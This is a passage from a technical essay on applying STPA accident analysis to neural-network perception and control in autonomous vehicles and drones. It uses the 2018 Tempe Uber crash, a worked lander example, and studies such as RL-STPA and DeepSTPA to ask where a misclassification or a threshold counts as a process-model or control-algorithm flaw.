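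| Place of the network | The feedback is | A wrong label is | What the analyst sees most easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The label | Wrong feedback | Missing backup sensors and cross-checks |
| Part of the controller that updates the process model | The image | A misinterpretation of correct feedback | Errors in labelling, tracking and timing |
| Separate controller | The image | An unsafe output of that controller | Training decisions, and outputs that permit or trigger an action |

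For a network that labels objects for a planner, the middle row is usually the most useful because it separates the image, the label and the planner's decision, so an investigator can check each against the log.

### The argument for a process-model flaw

The case for treating a misclassification as a process-model flaw has four premises:

1. The planner chooses control actions using the object list.
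2. An object's class is a value in that list, and the planner's choice depends on it.
3. When the planner gave the unsafe control action, the class in the list differed from the real object.
4. The difference helps to explain the unsafe control action.

The planner chooses its actions based on the object list, so the list is part of its process model. A wrong value that helped cause the unsafe control action is therefore a process-model flaw. Molloy and McDermid (2022) similarly argue in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* that the decision-making part of the system has to treat the vehicle's "world model" as true, because it has no other source to check it against. A correct decision rule can therefore produce unsafe behaviour when the world model is wrong.

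An investigator should check each premise in the particular case. Some vehicles have a separate emergency brake that responds to distance and closing speed, whatever the object is. The object's class is not part of that brake's process model, so misclassification cannot explain why the brake failed to act.

It can also be hard to say whether a class differed from reality, because developers choose what each class covers. They decide, for example, whether a person pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian or a cyclist, and instruct the people who label the training images accordingly. The investigator should therefore look at what the planner predicts from a label. If it predicts that a "bicycle" will travel along its lane, the label is wrong for a person walking a bicycle across the road, even though the image contains a bicycle.

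An investigator can test whether the wrong label helps to explain the vehicle's action by replaying the log with the right label and running the planner again. If the vehicle now brakes, the wrong label was part of the explanation. If it still does not brake, correcting the label was not enough, and the investigator should look for a second flaw before dismissing the first.

### The objection that this is only bad feedback

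One might object that the planner worked correctly with the information it had, and that the error was in the feedback it received. A finding about the process model would then place the error in the wrong part of the system.

An accident can involve both wrong feedback and a flawed process model, as the loss of Mars Polar Lander did. Leveson and Thomas count wrong feedback among the causes of an inadequate process model. Where the analyst places the network in the control structure changes the explanation of how the mismatch arose, but under any placement the list contained "vehicle" where there was a pedestrian.

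A finding should not stop at the object list, because engineers can't tell what to repair from "the process model was wrong" alone. Leveson and Thomas require analysts to explain why the feedback was inadequate in any scenario that involves inadequate feedback, since nobody can prevent the problem without knowing its cause.

### Hard cases

Many wrong labels do no harm. Molloy and McDermid show the display of a Tesla whose software had registered a cloud formation as a crossing truck. They consider this unlikely to be hazardous because the false truck disappears as the car drives on. The label makes the process model inaccurate, but it explains no unsafe control action, so it is not a flaw for the purposes of an accident investigation. In another of their examples, the software labels the moon as an amber traffic light. This label becomes a flaw if the car brakes for it in traffic, because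 the driver behind may not expect this and could run into the car.

The list can also contain the right class and a wrong prediction. Suppose it correctly shows a pedestrian at the kerb, with a predicted path along the pavement, and the pedestrian steps into the road. This can be a process-model flaw even though nothing was misclassified, because Leveson's definition includes the ways the process can change. The recommendation should then concern the prediction software, because training the classifier on more pictures of pedestrians would not help. If the software predicted several paths and gave a realistic probability to the one into the road, the model was adequate, and investigators would need to find out why the planner ignored that path.

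A network may also have no correct label for an object. If it can only choose between "vehicle", "pedestrian" and "bicycle", any label it gives to a horse will be wrong. The developers introduced this flaw when they chose the labels, whether or not the training images included horses. Leveson and Thomas mention a related problem, in which a controller ignores correct feedback because its process model has no suitable condition to update.

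Adding the label "other" lets the network classify the horse correctly, but the flaw may remain. If the planner treats all "other" objects as stationary, it will still predict the horse's movement incorrectly.

Finally, the software may detect an object but not classify it, and then discard it. Molloy and McDermid include this among their types of perception failure. One possible cause is a threshold, the minimum score an object needs before the software adds it to the list.

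### A pedestrian with a probability of 0.3

Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.3 that an object ahead is a pedestrian, and the software discards everything below 0.5. The object is a pedestrian, and the vehicle hits it. Suppose also that the network's probabilities are calibrated, so about 300 of every 1,000 objects with a score near 0.3 are pedestrians.

Whether the vehicle should have braked depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability of a pedestrian, F the cost of braking for nothing and C the cost of a collision. For simplicity, assume that braking always prevents the collision and costs nothing when there really is a pedestrian. The expected costs are then:

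- braking: (1 − p) · F
- not braking: p · C

Braking is better when p · C is greater than (1 − p) · F, which means

p > F / (F + C)

If braking for nothing has a loss of 1 and a collision has a loss of 1,000, braking has the lower expected loss whenever the probability of a pedestrian is above 1/1,001, or about 0.001. At a probability of 0.3, the expected loss is 0.7 with braking and 300 without it. A threshold of 0.5 would be correct only if braking for nothing were as bad as hitting a pedestrian.

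The conclusion does not depend much on the exact penalties. Sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision, so one might set the penalty for false braking at 100. The limit then rises to about 0.09, still far below 0.3. Ignoring this pedestrian would be right only if the penalty for false braking were more than about 430.

When the network assigns a low probability to an obstacle, the planner can slow the car gently and wait for the next image, which arrives within a fraction of a second and may settle the matter. A car that braked hard at every probability above 0.001 might be impossible to drive in traffic. The need to avoid false alarms is a reason for a graduated response, but it does not justify treating a 0.3 probability of an obstacle as an empty road.

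The threshold is therefore a flaw in the control algorithm, because the network's estimate was sound and the rule for using it gave the wrong result. A threshold determines which risks the vehicle disregards, so it belongs to the control algorithm even if a programmer has put it in the perception code. Under the four premises, one could also call this a process-model flaw because the planner's list contained no pedestrian. That would describe the list accurately but direct the engineers to the network, which did not need repair. The finding can still mention the missing list entry as a consequence of the rule.

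This reasoning depends on calibration, which an investigator has to check. Molloy and McDermid warn that learned models' confidence figures often lack a sound statistical basis, and that the models are often overconfident about inputs that were rare in training. Suppose a pedestrian receives a score of 0.0005, below the limit of 0.001. If the scores are calibrated, one in 2,000 objects with that score is a pedestrian, and this was one of them. Neither the estimate nor the rule was unreasonable, and the remaining risk calls for another protection, such as a second sensor. But if one in 20 objects with that score is a pedestrian, the score was far too low, and the finding is a process-model flaw.

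In *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023) applied STPA to a driverless vehicle that might come too close to pedestrians, and derived 103 loss scenarios from 12 unsafe control actions. For the vehicle's control units, they found it unnecessary to separate control-algorithm flaws from process-model flaws, because they could not tell the possible causes apart.

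That point is fair for an early design, before anyone has trained the network or chosen the threshold. After an accident, the investigator has the finished software and perhaps the logged score. The remedies also differ, since lowering a threshold is very different from retraining a network.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at a place without a crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had equipped the vehicle, a Volvo XC90, with its own automated driving system. A human operator was supposed to supervise the system but was looking down for most of the last six seconds before impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the system's data to reconstruct how it had classified Herzberg.

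The software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other" (unknown). It predicted an object's path from a goal and a tracking history, which was the series of positions where the system had already detected the object. The goal depended largely on the object's class. For example, the goal for a vehicle in a travel lane would normally be to continue along that lane.

Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using that object's history. It assigned no goal to objects classified as "other" and treated them as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk.

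| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the test vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the test vehicle's lane |
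| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the test vehicle's lane and fully on its path |

The first entry comes from the radar and the rest from the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the impact, but it never predicted that she would walk across the road. With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around a stationary object. By 1.2 seconds, this was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency.

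Much of the prediction error came from losing the tracking history. The software needed positions from at least two moments to detect that an object was moving sideways, but each change of class left it with only one usable position, so it predicted that the object would stay where it was. When a class did persist for a moment, the software used the goal associated with that class and predicted that Herzberg was travelling in the left lane in the same direction as the traffic.

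Correcting one label in the log would probably not have changed the outcome. If the class had switched to "pedestrian" 2.6 seconds before the impact, the software would have dropped the history again and found no goal to assign, because there was no crosswalk nearby. According to the NTSB, the software might have predicted a crossing from the observed velocities if it had continuously detected her and classified her as a pedestrian.

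Uber later ran the sensor data through a September 2018 version of the software, which keeps an object's history when its class changes. Uber states in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* that this version would have classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and started braking more than 4 seconds before that time. This suggests that the sensors had supplied enough information and that the software misinterpreted it. It does not show how much keeping the history helped, because the new version also classified her correctly and included other changes.

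### The delay before braking

Even after detecting the emergency, the software did not brake hard. Uber had programmed a one-second "action suppression" for situations that required very hard or abrupt braking. During that second, the software withheld braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it added the pause because false alarms might cause extreme manoeuvres.

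After the pause, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the vehicle struck Herzberg at about 39 miles per hour.

By a rough calculation, removing the pause before braking would have reduced the impact speed only a little unless Uber had also let the brakes act faster. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the vehicle was travelling at 43 miles per hour and, judging by its recorded speeds, was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Uber limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Within these limits, braking without the pause would have reduced the impact speed to about 35 miles per hour. With the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23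 miles per hour.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have done better, but it was off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber feared that the two sets of radars would interfere, and the brake unit had no rule for choosing between two sources of commands. When Volvo later simulated its system with ideal sensors and 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, the brakes activated 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 variations. The process model kept the vehicle from reacting during several of the earlier seconds, but a different controller could still have prevented the crash or made it less severe shortly before impact.

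### Assigning the Tempe findings to the loop

| Finding | Part of the loop | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Vehicle", "bicycle" or "other" for a pedestrian | Process model: current state | The class led to a wrong goal or to none |
| Loss of tracking history at each change of class | Process model: updating | The software disregarded useful earlier positions |
| Assumption that "other" objects stay still | Process model: how the process can change | An unknown object may well be moving |
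| No goal for pedestrians away from crosswalks | Process model: how the process can change | The design left out a common behaviour |
| One-second pause before braking | Control algorithm | The software had already registered the emergency |
| No hard braking merely to reduce the impact | Control algorithm | The rule ruled out a useful action |
| Volvo's emergency braking switched off | Control structure | The vehicle lost a second controller that could brake |

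The process-model entries concern values and assumptions in the path-prediction software, so they do not depend on the type of classifier that produced the labels. The log and the design documents are enough to establish them.

The software had a class for pedestrians but no goal for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. These are easy to confuse, and the NTSB is not entirely consistent about them. In its factual chapter, the NTSB writes that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, which suggests that her location affected the class. In its analysis, it treats the failure to identify her and the missing goal as separate problems. The table follows the analysis, which agrees better with the description of how the software worked.

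The missing goal also raises a question about the process models of the developers, who control the design. Uber's test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered people crossing mid-block, and their training covered such situations.

### The terms of ISO 21448

In the car industry, engineers discuss errors like these in terms of the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), the subject of the 2022 standard ISO 21448. That standard deals with hazards that arise without any hardware or software failure, while an older one, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions.

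In ISO 21448, a triggering condition is the part of a driving scenario that sets off hazardous behaviour, and a functional insufficiency is the weakness in the system that makes this possible. Graubohm and colleagues discuss an example from the standard in which an emergency braking system brakes for a traffic sign because it misclassifies the sign. The triggering condition is the appearance of such a sign in the vehicle's surroundings, and the insufficiency is in the system's object classification. In an example of their own, low sun is the triggering condition, and the insufficiency is that the perception system is not robust enough against glare.

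Both terms fit the Tempe crash. The triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. The unstable classes, the unused history and the missing goal were functional insufficiencies, and the one-second pause was arguably another. The main difference from STAMP is that "functional insufficiency" is broader. It means that the design could not cope with the situation, whether the object list was wrong or the planner used a correct list badly.

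An insufficiency is a lasting property of a design, present even while the vehicle is parked, whereas a process-model flaw arises at particular moments, so an investigator can look for it in a log. One such moment was 2.5 seconds before the impact, when the list showed Herzberg on a path along the left lane.

The standard's STPA example equates an unsafe control action with "hazardous behaviour". Graubohm and colleagues disagree, because they define hazardous behaviour as the movement of the vehicle and an unsafe control action as an error in what a controller sends to another controller or an actuator. In Tempe, the hazardous behaviour was driving on towards Herzberg, and the unsafe control action was the missing brake command. The distinction matters when a correct command never reaches the brakes, because the vehicle can then behave hazardously without an unsafe control action.

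The ISO terms have a practical advantage, because a triggering condition describes a situation that testers can recreate. Graubohm and colleagues linked 55 of their loss scenarios to 18 triggering conditions, some of which were each relevant to more than 40 scenarios. An accident report can use both vocabularies by naming the triggering condition and stating which part of the loop was inadequate.

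A component's safety rating under ISO 26262 does not show whether this work is necessary. In the hands-off driving example, Abbaspour and colleagues rated unintended activation as "quality management", a category with no special safety requirements, because the driver remains responsible. Their SOTIF analysis of the same feature still found a hazard that could cause severe injuries.

### The York method

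Molloy and McDermid start with the output of perception and ask how it could be wrong. They adapted HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry in which analysts apply a list of guidewords to the flow through each pipe. The guideword "less", which might suggest a reduced flow in a pipe, prompts analysts of a perception system to consider that the software identifies fewer objects than are present.

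Other guidewords include "other than" for a wrong class, "reverse" for a wrong direction of movement, and "late" for an object that the system identifies too late. Molloy and McDermid added "intermittent" for objects or labels that come and go. For every deviation, the analysts record the situation, the possible hazard, its causes and any safety requirements. For instance, if lane-centring software recognises the hard shoulder "as well as" the road as drivable, the vehicle might drive onto the shoulder.

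The method's central term is the hazardous internal system state, which arises when the system's model of its surroundings or of itself differs significantly from the real world. The definition includes "significantly" because every model lags slightly behind events and has limited precision. A hazardous internal system state is very close to a process-model flaw. The qualification is useful in STAMP too, because a mismatch as small as a five-centimetre position error will rarely explain a crash.

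Molloy and McDermid see merit in STPA for analysing whole vehicles, but consider a flow-based model more suitable for perception, which mainly processes information. Their guidewords cover errors that an analyst looking only at single images might miss. Molloy and McDermid classify the repeated changes of label in Tempe as "intermittent" and give the recognition of Herzberg as a pedestrian, 1.2 seconds before the impact, as an example of "late". According to the NTSB, however, the system never recognised her as a pedestrian, and at that moment it registered a bicycle in the vehicle's path.

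The guideword "intermittent" describes the changing labels but doesn't explain why they were so dangerous. The same changes might have had little effect in a system that kept its tracking history. Molloy and McDermid acknowledge that analysts must know the design and the driving situation to tell whether a deviation is hazardous. A control-loop analysis can provide this knowledge by tracing the label through the predicted path to the brake command. It therefore makes sense to use the guidewords to list the ways the object list could be wrong, then use STPA to find which of these errors would lead the planner to an unsafe control action.

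## Policy networks without readable state variables

The Tempe investigators could read "bicycle" in a log because Uber's software kept an object list. A policy network computes control actions from observations, and its intermediate values are unlabelled. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to AI, keeps STAMP's standard definition, under which each controller contains a process model and a control algorithm. An analyst who follows this definition has to decide what the process model of a policy network is, and there are at least four possible answers.

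### Four candidate answers

Suppose a policy network controls the engine of a small lander. At each moment it receives altitude and speed readings and either fires the engine or leaves it off. The lander descends on a parachute at a steady 40 metres per second. Once the engine fires, it slows the lander by 10 metres per second every second. Stopping from speed v at deceleration a takes a distance of v²/(2a), so the engine should start at an altitude of 80 metres. The trained network's unsafe control action is to start the engine too late, at 60 metres, and the lander hits the ground at 20 metres per second.

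One answer is that the process model is the dynamics implicit in the weights. The footnote in Leveson and Thomas's handbook supports this, because it treats the three terms of a PID controller as beliefs about how the process behaves and says that wrong beliefs can make the controller unstable. Training tunes a network's weights much as an engineer tunes those terms. Starting the engine at 60 metres would be right if it slowed the lander by 13.3 metres per second every second, so one could say that the weights contain the wrong deceleration.

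The comparison with a PID controller is limited because nobody can identify which of the network's weights encode the lander's deceleration. Even a PID controller's terms reflect more than the dynamics. Engineers may choose a high gain because the vehicle is heavy or because they want a fast response, and nobody can tell which from the gain alone.

Another answer is that the current state of the process is represented in the network's activations or memory. A network without memory computes each command from the latest observation alone, so any internal estimate of altitude lasts for a single step. A recurrent network passes some of its internal values to the next step, so it could carry a false touchdown signal forward, as Mars Polar Lander's software did. An investigator can test whether a network retains information by giving it the same final observation after two different histories.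 If the commands differ, the network has retained something from earlier steps, but the test does not show what that information represents, which researchers investigate with probes.

The analyst could also attribute a state to the network from its behaviour, for instance by writing that it acted as if the lander were 20 metres higher than it was. This requires only a log of observations and actions. But Virgo and colleagues point out that another observer might attribute a different state.

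Finally, the analyst could say that the network has no process model, only a rule that links observations to actions. Every unsafe action that follows a correct observation is then a flaw in the control algorithm. For the lander, the analyst would find that the rule left the engine off at 80 metres and 40 metres per second. With this approach, the analyst claims nothing beyond what the log shows and can still distinguish bad readings from bad responses to good readings. Its weakness is that every accident with good sensor data gets the same explanation, which is usually followed by a recommendation for more training.

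| Answer | What would support it | Finding for the lander |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics implicit in the weights | Behaviour that suits a different engine across many conditions | The weights fit a stronger engine |
| State in activations or memory | An internal quantity that tracks altitude and affects the command | The internal altitude was too high |
| State attributed from behaviour | A log that fits the description | The network acted as if the lander were higher |
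| No process model | A log of correct readings and a late command | The rule started the engine too late |

The line between process model and control algorithm can be unclear even in ordinary software. Leveson and Thomas describe an autobrake that gives no brake command because it wrongly assumes that an earlier command worked and the aircraft is already braking. They list this as a common flaw in the control algorithm, but the assumption is about the state of the aircraft, so it could equally be classed as an error in the process model. The classification matters little in this case, because an engineer will find the same lines of code either way.

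### Why behaviour does not fix the boundary

Let p be the policy, a function that gives an action for every observation x. Dividing the controller into a process model and a control algorithm means writing p as two steps:

p(x) = g(f(x))

The function f turns the observation into an estimate of the process, and g turns the estimate into an action. But many different pairs of f and g produce the same p. At one extreme, f passes the observation on unchanged and g computes the action, while at the other, f computes the action and g passes it on. Applying a reversible change to the output of f and undoing it in g also turns any pair into another that produces the same p.

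The lander shows how this affects a finding. Let x be the altitude reading during a descent at 40 metres per second. Two descriptions of the controller are:

- f(x) = x, and g fires the engine at 60 metres or below. The altitude is right and the rule is wrong.
- f(x) = x + 20, and g fires the engine at 80 metres or below. The rule is right and the altitude is wrong.

At a reading of 70 metres, the estimate is 70 in one description and 90 in the other, and the engine stays off in both. At 60 metres, the engine fires in both. The two descriptions give the same engine behaviour at every altitude reading, so an investigator could record either a control-algorithm flaw or a process-model flaw from the same log.

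Tests at other speeds help somewhat. A correct controller would start the engine at 80 metres when the lander descends at 40 metres per second, and at 180 metres when it descends at 60. The table compares five accounts of the faulty controller.

| What is wrong | Part of the controller | Start at 40 m/s | Start at 60 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude overestimated by 20 m | Process model: current state | 60 m | 160 m |
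| Touchdown speed of 20 m/s as the target, instead of 0 | Goal | 60 m | 160 m |
| Deceleration of 13.3 m/s² assumed, instead of 10 | Process model: dynamics | 60 m | 135 m |
| Speed underestimated by about 13% | Process model: current state | 60 m | 135 m |
| Fixed threshold of 60 m at any speed | Control algorithm | 60 m | 60 m |

If the network starts the engine at 135 metres in the second test, the investigator can rule out the fixed threshold and the altitude error. A wrong deceleration and a wrong speed remain possible, and these two predict the same starting altitude at every speed. The altitude error and the wrong target also predict the same starting altitude as each other at every speed, because slowing to 20 metres per second instead of 0 always shortens the braking distance by exactly 20 metres with this engine.

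A test with another engine could distinguish the altitude error from the wrong target, if the network received the thrust as an input. But someone could then propose a target that varies with thrust and also fits the new results. Tests therefore narrow the accounts an investigator is willing to consider, but they don't leave only one possible account.

The same problem occurs in controllers that engineers deliberately build in two parts. An observer estimates the state of a process from measurements, and a feedback rule turns the estimate into a command. For each part, the designer chooses numbers called poles, which determine how quickly errors die away. *On a Property of Compensators Designed by the Separation Principle* (1993) proves that the designer can swap the two sets of poles without changing how the whole controller responds to measurements.

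A cart on a rail gives a simple case. The controller sets the cart's speed u and measures its distance y from a target point. It keeps an estimate z of that distance and uses

u = −K · z

rate of change of z = u + L · (y − z)

K sets the strength of the feedback rule, and L sets how fast the estimate moves towards the measurement. If somebody holds the cart 7 metres from the target, a controller with K = 2 and L = 5 settles on an estimate of 5 metres, and one with K = 5 and L = 2 settles on an estimate of 2 metres. Both command a speed of −10. If both start with an estimate of 0, they give identical commands for every sequence of measurements, although their estimates differ throughout. An engineer therefore needs access to the estimate, z, to tell whether it is 2 metres off or 5.

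This argument concerns only behaviour, but an investigator can also inspect the intermediate values a real network computes. Suppose one unit in the lander's network always has a value 20 more than the altitude. This is an overestimated altitude only if the rest of the network uses it as an altitude. If a later layer subtracts the 20, the offset is harmless. Evidence from inside the network therefore has to cover both whether a quantity is present and how the network uses it.

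If every remaining account leads to the same repair, such as retraining in a corrected simulator, the investigator doesn't need to choose between them. The report can describe the late engine start and list the accounts. The choice matters when the accounts predict different behaviour in untested conditions or require different repairs. For example, an altitude error might come from the code that scales the sensor reading before it reaches the network, which engineers can correct without retraining.

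### Wrong information and wrong goals

The wrong touchdown target in the table is one case of a more general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn about a person's goals from the person's behaviour. They describe the person by a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, whatever procedure turns the reward function into behaviour. In this model, the planner covers all the ways people fall short of their goals, including false beliefs.

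Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour, which makes the planner compatible with every goal. More observation would not help identify the person's goal, because the theorem holds even when the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

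A natural reply is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails too, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest. Applied to the lander, three of these are:

- The planner ignores all goals and simply carries out the network's policy.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the network does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward.
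- The reward is −1 for whatever the network does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward.

Under the second explanation, the lander makes no mistake, because it is rewarded for crashing at 20 metres per second. Reversing both the goal and the planner in any sensible explanation also gives an explanation that produces the same behaviour and is about as simple. The paper supports the remaining step, that a sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, with qualitative arguments and presents it as a conjecture. The first theorem does not depend on this conjecture, and it is enough to show that behaviour alone cannot distinguish wrong information from wrong goals.

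Observers can still compare explanations if they make assumptions. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. In one example, a person takes a longer route to a vegetarian café. The person may be avoiding a doughnut shop on the shorter route for fear of giving in to temptation, or may have set out for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. The program calculates how probable each combination of preferences and beliefs is, given the route. The route is evidence of a liking for noodles only if the person thought the noodle shop was open, so the program cannot infer the preference without also taking the belief into account.

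In another example, a person eats at a doughnut shop twice and at the vegetarian café once. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that the person actually prefers the café, because it allows for temptation. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain walks like these, people offered a similar range of explanations.

An accident investigator could assign probabilities to the five accounts of the lander in the same way and update them after each test. The result would depend on which accounts were on the list and on their starting probabilities. Everyday experience provides reasonable starting points for people, but investigators have much less experience with networks, which may have learned rules that no person would follow.

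Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about goals and rationality, which behaviour cannot supply. Accident analysis starts with some of these. The safety constraints require the lander to touch down slowly, so the analyst does not have to infer what it should have done. The developers' records can also show what training actually rewarded. If they show that the reward function penalised only touchdowns faster than 20 metres per second, they strongly support the wrong-target account. The finding then applies to the developers, who specified the wrong goal.

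### RL-STPA and the drone study

Analysts have applied STPA to policy networks without settling any of this. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapt the method to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from a score. They argue that the decision behind a particular control action is hard to isolate in such a network, and that analysing every combination of situation and action at once would take far too much computation.

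RL-STPA keeps the first step of STPA, in which analysts name the losses and hazards. Analysts then divide the mission into subtasks instead of modelling the control structure. They can divide it by phase, by expert judgement, or by grouping situations that produce similar activation patterns in the network. Developers train the network on the whole mission but test it on each subtask separately.

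The remaining steps rely on experiments. Analysts identify unsafe control actions for each subtask and then search for the conditions in which these occur, by disturbing the simulation in a systematic way. The suggested disturbances include:

- sensor noise, a delay of up to five frames, and the loss of up to half the field of view
- noise in the actuators and a response lag of up to five time steps
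- wind of up to 40 miles per hour, fog and moving obstacles

The results lead to limits on where the system may operate and to changes in its training. Analysts then repeat the tests on the retrained network.

Senczyszyn and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated quadrotor drone that delivers a package in a forest. The drone has a lidar, satellite positioning and motion sensors. It must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and deliver the package within half a metre of the target. The researchers trained the network for 20 million time steps and divided the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. The published results focus on obstacle avoidance, in which the drone starts on one side of a tree and has to reach a point on the other.

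They ran 20 episodes in each condition. The 95 percent confidence intervals in the table are calculated from their success rates and give the range of true rates reasonably compatible with each result.

| Wind speed | Successful episodes | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 20 of 20 | 100% | 83% to 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 20 of 20 | 100% | 83% to 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 19 of 20 | 95% | 75% to almost 100% |
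| 9 m/s | 11 of 20 | 55% | 32% to 77% |
| 18 m/s | 8 of 20 | 40% | 19% to 64% |

The fall from 100 percent in still air to 55 percent at 9 metres per second is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The further fall to 40 percent at 18 metres per second could be, since the two intervals overlap widely. Even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true failure rate of one in six. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent, the team would need about 300 episodes without a failure, which should be feasible in a simulator.

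Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with wind of up to 4.5 metres per second. But one of the 20 episodes at that wind speed failed, and even in still air the drone came closer to the tree than the 0.25-metre minimum, which the analysis itself lists as a hazard. The 100 percent success rate doesn't reflect this because it measures only whether the drone reached the other side.

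The study names four unsafe control actions for the subtask. The network may fail to provide "obstacle avoidance" near an obstacle, provide it when there is no obstacle, provide it too late, or provide it with too little force. But "obstacle avoidance" is the analysts' name for behaviour that the network produces through many small commands. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not necessarily specify individual control actions and suggest "unsafe agent actions" might be a better term.

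They attribute the failures in wind of 9 metres per second mainly to the wrong strength of avoidance, which was sometimes too low and sometimes too high. This describes what went wrong but does not explain it. The study does not name a process model for the network, and each of the four candidate answers would explain the failures differently:

- The weights may suit a drone in still air, where a given command produces a different movement.
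- The activations may contain no estimate of the sideways drift, or a wrong one.
- An observer could attribute to the network the assumption that the air is still.
- An analyst who denies that there is a process model would say that the rule gives commands of the wrong strength in wind.

Senczyszyn and colleagues say they can find correlations between conditions and failures but have only a limited understanding of the causes. Their remedy is further training, with 3 million time steps at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They do not report whether it worked.

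RL-STPA leaves out the control structure, which would have helped with one part of the explanation. Leveson and Thomas start from a controller's responsibilities, work out what information it needs to fulfil them, and then identify feedback that could supply it. For example, a drone's controller needs to know how fast the drone is drifting to keep its distance from a tree in wind. Analysts can check whether the observations contain this information without looking inside the network. If they don't, the problem is missing feedback, and further training with the same sensors may bring little improvement. Otherwise, the problem lies in how the network responds to the information.

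RL-STPA is still useful for finding the conditions in which a network fails. It doesn't assume that the network has any internal state, and in practice treats it as a rule without a process model. An investigator could use RL-STPA's tests to reproduce an accident and measure how much wind it takes to cause one, but would need other evidence to explain why the network responded as it did.

### Control loops inside the network

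DeepSTPA, the 2023 method that draws control loops for the layers of a network, takes the opposite approach. Qi and colleagues developed it after searching for work that combined STPA with machine learning. They kept 31 of the 144 papers they found. By their count, 17 of the 31 modified STPA, usually by combining it with another method, but only two modelled the system's development as well as its operation. Qi and colleagues consider this a serious gap, because a network may fail because of its data, design or training.

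DeepSTPA's main example is an emergency braking system controlled by a deep Q-network. For each available action, the network calculates a Q-value, which estimates the total future reward if the system takes that action now. The system then takes the action with the highest Q-value. DeepSTPA lists "the kernel size or stride is too large" in a convolutional layer as one of this system's unsafe control actions.

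A convolutional layer moves a small window across an image and calculates a result at each position. The kernel size is the width of the window, and the stride is the number of pixels it moves each time. With a stride of 4, the window stops about three times across a pedestrian 12 pixels wide, but with a stride of 16 it may stop once or not at all. Too large a stride can therefore discard detail that later layers need.

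The stride is a fixed design choice, not a control action of the layer. It is the same in every situation, so it lacks the context that Leveson and Thomas require of an unsafe control action, and it cannot come too late or stop too soon. The unsafe control action is the network's failure to give a brake command while the car is driving, which the stride may help explain.

The stride does fit the definition at the level of the developers. A developer is a controller of the design process, setting the stride is a control action, and test results are the feedback. An analyst could write, "The developer sets a stride of 16 for a network that must detect pedestrians 12 pixels wide." This statement has a source and a context, and it leads to useful questions about the developer's own process model. Perhaps the developer expected pedestrians to appear much larger, or had no test results for distant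 ones.

Qi and colleagues also list a difference between the estimated Q-value and the true maximum as an unsafe control action. This item is more relevant to the network's process model, since a mismatch between an estimate and reality sounds much more like a process-model flaw. An investigator can also read the estimates, because the network calculates one number for each named action.

A Q-value is a poor substitute for a state variable, however, because it combines information with goals. Suppose that braking has a Q-value of −1, for the discomfort it causes, and that not braking has a Q-value of −0.5, so the system doesn't brake. If nothing else counts against not braking, the value of −0.5 corresponds to a collision probability of 0.005 when the reward for a collision is −100, and 0.05 when the reward is −10. If the true probability was 0.05, the network underestimated the risk in the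 first case, while in the second it estimated the risk correctly and the developers had set the penalty too low.

An investigator can settle this simple case by reading the reward function. In a real system, a Q-value also covers everything that may happen later, so the investigator can't derive a single probability from it. The braking example does suggest a sensible design, in which the network outputs estimates such as the probability of a collision separately from the value of each action.

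The method's recommendations are less specific than its diagrams. Qi and colleagues propose reducing the error in the Q-values by varying the training data more, balancing trying new actions with repeating successful ones, reusing past experience in training, and adding reward signals. These standard techniques would suit almost any network of this kind, and they do not follow from a finding about what this one failed to represent.

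### A network with a separate safety monitor

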